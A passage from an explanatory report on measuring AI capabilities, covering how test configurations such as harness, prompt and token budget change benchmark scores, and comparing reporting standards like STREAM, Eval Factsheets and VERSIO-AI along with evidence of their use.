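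### When "the model can" is warranted

How stable a result has to be depends on the claim. Let $r(c)$ be the model's success rate under configuration $c$, and let $t$ be the rate the claim implies.

| Claim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The model can do Y in at least one set-up | $r(c) \geq t$ for one $c$ that doesn't supply the solution |
| The model can do Y | $r(c) \geq t$ for every $c$ that a reader might plausibly assume |
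| Model A is better than model B at Y | A leads under every plausible $c$, with both models using the same one |
| The model can't do Y | $r(c) < t$ even after serious attempts at elicitation |

Each requirement has to hold by more than the margin of error. In practice, a tester should vary at least the following:

- the wording of the prompt
- the harness, including its memory and tools
- the token budget and number of attempts
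- the route to the model, if the claim is about a product
- the tasks themselves, using new ones of the same kind

Testers who can't vary every condition should start with those that had the largest effects in similar tests. For multiple-choice questions, this may mean checking the token budget and the host before the temperature. For long tasks, it usually means starting with the harness. Testing a few configurations picked at random is a poor substitute because, even if all $k$ of them succeed, the failure rate across all configurations could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$ at the 95% confidence level, which is 45% for five configurations.

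A tester can also swap one part at a time to find out how much of a success is due to the model. On ARC-AGI-3, replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raised the best score by 55 points, and then switching Astra to the Provider Adapter harness raised it by another 37, so the model and the harness both made a large difference. If a weaker model does just as well with the same harness, the harness probably accounts for most of the success.

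The test gives different answers for claims from the earlier cases.

| Claim | Evidence | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| The larger gpt-oss model answers about three-quarters of GPQA Diamond questions correctly | 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures at high reasoning effort | Yes, given enough tokens and a reliable host |
| Astra is much better than Sol at ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% against 7.8% with the Standard harness | Probably, though nobody has published the matching comparison with the adapter |
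| Astra plays ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly | 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the other | Only if the claim names the adapter |
| Gemini Ultra is better than GPT-4 at MMLU | The order depends on the procedure | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't solve a tall Tower of Hanoi | It failed when writing out the moves but could write a program that solved the puzzle | Only if the claim excludes writing a program |

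A claim can also come to need a qualifier while the model and the test stay the same, because readers' likely assumptions change over time. In 2023 few people would have expected a chatbot to run code, so a result obtained without tools needed less explanation than it does now.

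## Reporting standards and what they can fix

Reporting standards specify which conditions of a test its testers should publish, so that the choice isn't left to each tester. In AI, these standards go back to model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI and Anthropic continue the practice with the long system cards they release with new models.

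Model cards include scores, but Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) object in *Eval Factsheets* that the cards offer no structured way to record how the tester obtained them. *Eval Factsheets* is one of four recent attempts to fill this gap.

| Proposal | What it documents | Length | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmark results in a model report | 28 criteria | The developer and any evaluators it hires | Before the report comes out |
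| Eval Factsheets | A benchmark and its method | 27 questions | Whoever made the benchmark | Once per benchmark |
| Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card | The reasoning that leads from scores to a capability | 4 parts | The evaluator | While designing and analysing the test |
| VERSIO-AI | An academic paper that tests a language model | 13 items | The authors, with editors, reviewers and funders to enforce it | Before publication |

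### What the four proposals ask

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most demanding standard. Its criteria include whether the report specifies "the exact model version(s) tested" and gives the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting a stricter requirement earns full credit. For elicitation, the minimum is to describe the prompts and sampling and state whether the model had tools or a harness. Full credit also requires the token or time limits, the temperature and, if possible, example prompts. The model report itself must contain all of this. A company that leaves out the human scores gets no credit for them, even if they are in the benchmark's original paper.

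An Eval Factsheet describes a test rather than a particular model's run, so one factsheet can serve every model that takes the test. It includes who or what judges the answers, where the questions came from and the test's known limitations. The sample factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, states that "prompt formatting affects performance by 10%". A reader then knows to look for the prompt, but only the tester can say which prompt a given model received.

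Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to explain their inference. On their card, evaluators first state what a higher score should mean and whether the tasks depend on separate skills. They then answer the question "Which factors are averaged over or held fixed?" Finally, they check, where feasible, whether another theory of capability would lead to the same conclusion.

VERSIO-AI, the checklist from Gringras and Salahshoor, has items such as "Tool use and retrieval" and "Access or evaluation date window". Three of the 13 form a core that they estimate would take about two sentences in a methods section:

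- the exact model version
- the "declared capability frame", meaning whether the paper claims to describe the best available AI or something narrower
- whether reasoning was on or off, if the model has that setting

A paper that tested the small model gpt-5.4-mini and claimed to describe the frontier would fail the second of these. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject without review any paper that fails one of the three.

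This rule is still unsettled. In the separate VERSIO-AI specification and its journal template, the grounds for rejection are a missing model version or test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two versions of the rule. The choice matters because fewer than a fifth of the full papers in their audit gave a test date. Neither version requires papers to report the harness, which is item 10 on the full list, so a paper could meet the core requirements and still report Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the harness used.

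### Rewriting "the model scored 90%"

The full lists are far too long for a headline or an abstract. A writer who wants to report Gemini Ultra's MMLU result in one sentence could replace "the model scored 90%" with this:

> In Google's 2023 tests, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU with a special 32-answer procedure and 83.7% with five worked examples.

The opening words show that the developer ran the test and that the model is old. The sentence doesn't explain the procedure, but the second score makes up for much of that by showing that the procedure added about 6 points to the usual result. To compare Ultra with GPT-4, a reader would also need GPT-4's scores under both procedures.

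By the standards' own criteria, the sentence does badly. (STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, so the first row applies its criteria by analogy.)

| Standard | What the sentence satisfies | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Half credit for a clear summary of performance | Whether the tested version was the released one, any tools, the margin of error |
| Eval Factsheets | Nothing, because the questions are about MMLU itself | A factsheet for MMLU, which a reader could look up by name |
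| Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card | Part of the question about which factors varied | What a higher score means |
| VERSIO-AI | Parts of the items on prompting and sampling | An exact model identifier, the test dates, the capability frame |

Even reporting both scores probably earns no extra credit under STREAM. Its criterion for results under alternative conditions is meant for conditions that bear on safety, such as different safeguards or access to tools, so a different way of sampling answers doesn't usually count.

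A report could also do well on a checklist without leading anyone to write a sentence like this. The checklists ensure that the conditions are available somewhere, but someone still has to pick out the one or two that would change the reader's conclusion, and those differ from result to result.

### Evidence of use

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which they had helped to write. The report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

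Sixteen of the criteria were each met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. None met the other seven. For example, no report gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the typical report in 2025 was probably worse.

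The three reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether anyone follows it, and public evidence of adoption since then is hard to find. One later change fits its recommendations. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for its biology tests and suggested sharing them more publicly, and the 2026 system card for Astra prints them beside the scores. OpenAI may have made this change for its own reasons.

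Outside evaluators have their own standards. SecureBio, two of whose staff helped write STREAM, says it follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard in every model assessment. It also says it has published some of its findings independently of the developer, as it did for GPT-5.5.

*Evaluation Cards*, which is separate from Jo and Wilson's similarly named card, compiles public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database. Of these results, 96.5% still lack at least one setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature, the token limit or the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. Some of the missing settings may be in the original documents, since a setting that nobody copied into the database would presumably also count as missing.

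Official guidance covers parts of the problem. STREAM describes dangerous-capability evaluations as a key component of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has published guidelines on elicitation, but according to STREAM, neither these nor other recent proposals cover the whole evaluation in a form that developers could easily use in a model report.

According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in a report that AI standards often lack a formal way to measure their adoption, and it outlines a method for checking whether a standard achieves its goals. All four proposals here would benefit from such a check, but so far only VERSIO-AI has a follow-up audit planned.

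### Dangerous details and spoiled tests

A complete account of a biological test of an AI model could help someone build a weapon. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, sorts the details of such tests into three tiers. Companies would publish their main findings, public benchmark results and the study's limitations. They would share in-depth evaluation methods only within trusted networks, and keep the model's specific vulnerabilities private.

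That middle tier may conflict with STREAM, since a tester's methods include many of the conditions a reader needs. STREAM lets a company leave out a hazardous detail if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's confirmation in the report. A reader then knows that a competent body has checked the elicitation, but still can't tell whether two models were tested under the same conditions.

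The objection applies to fewer conditions than it might seem. Disclosing the name of ARC Prize's harness, the success rate behind METR's time horizons or the rule against code in Apple's puzzles would not help anyone build a weapon. Reed and colleagues point out that companies may also have commercial reasons not to disclose their elicitation methods, but those reasons are a weaker excuse for omitting details such as the number of attempts.

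Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. STREAM calls for only one sample question, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. The Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, so a single sample would have revealed 3% of it. The report gave no sample, so Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recall of facts.

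### Forms that nobody reads

Long checklists take time, and people may fill them in carelessly or not at all. *Evaluation Cards* makes this case against manual forms, which repeat work evaluators have already done for model cards and have seldom caught on. Even careful people make mistakes on these forms. The sample factsheet for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, describes it as a "continuous arena with periodic updates", which seems to describe Chatbot Arena, a different benchmark that the factsheet lists as similar.

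To discourage empty answers, STREAM asks about specifics, such as the experience of the people who wrote the test questions. A vague question, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed, invites a vague reply. Five people tried out a draft of STREAM on two model reports, and its wording was then clarified where needed. STREAM reports that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

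*Evaluation Cards* fills in its records automatically from existing sources. This saves the evaluator work, but software can't recover a setting that nobody published. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) avoids rigid formats and offers a way to analyse existing evaluations. It too depends on the evaluator having published enough to analyse.

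Some researchers would object to the extra work even if the forms were short. Developers use benchmarks to check quickly whether a change has helped, and a simple average is enough for that. Jo and Wilson accept such uses, but argue that the assumptions need stating once people use the scores for other purposes. A journalist who sees a score a month later doesn't have the configuration details that the team had when it compared two versions of its own model.

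Whether anyone checks the answers also matters. A journal editor can send a paper back, but nobody can refuse a model report that a company publishes itself. Outside scoring puts some pressure on companies. Before publishing, Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections.

### After the footnote

OpenAI's launch post for Astra disclosed the unusual harness in a footnote, but the 99.9% figure still spread without any mention of it. A standard for model reports would not have changed this, because the harness was already public. STREAM covers only model reports and VERSIO-AI only papers, so neither applies when other people repeat a result.

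VERSIO-AI comes closest to addressing the later stage, because its last item covers whether the conclusion matches the evidence. But Gringras and Salahshoor would put the three core disclosures in the methods section, although they are concerned about clinicians and officials who read only the abstract. The abstract would be a better place for the disclosures. At an estimated 500 characters, they would take up nearly a third of a typical 250-word abstract, so authors would have to shorten them, as in the sentence about Gemini Ultra, which is about 130 characters long.

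STREAM's rule about keeping everything in one document could also apply to announcements. A company that repeated a score in a launch post or on a product page would then have to repeat the decisive condition beside it, not just link to the technical report.

But stating a condition doesn't tell readers how much it matters. The o3 report disclosed that its virology test required a single correct answer to each question. In that format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder all-or-nothing format it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of the original report could not have known that the single-answer format masked this difference.

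Printing two results side by side solves this problem, because the gap between them is the effect of the condition. STREAM includes an example table in which an imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with a better harness, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra worked in much the same way, and several journalists reported both. Readers are also less likely to mistake a pair of scores for a fixed property of the model than a single score.

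Even when two scores are published together, people can quote one without the other, as OpenAI's post did with the higher score. Producing a second result also costs money, and for most models nobody has one to publish. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Those few cases may not be typical, but they suggest that where only one score exists, another organisation would often report a different one.

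Published figures can also change after people have copied them, as OpenAI's did within hours of Astra's launch. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the public site for *Evaluation Cards*, lets anyone report a wrong or missing number with a source, and it keeps a version record when it makes corrections. A developer could similarly list on its launch page the date of each change, the old and new figures, and the reason. Anyone who had copied an early figure and went back to check could then find out why it had changed.
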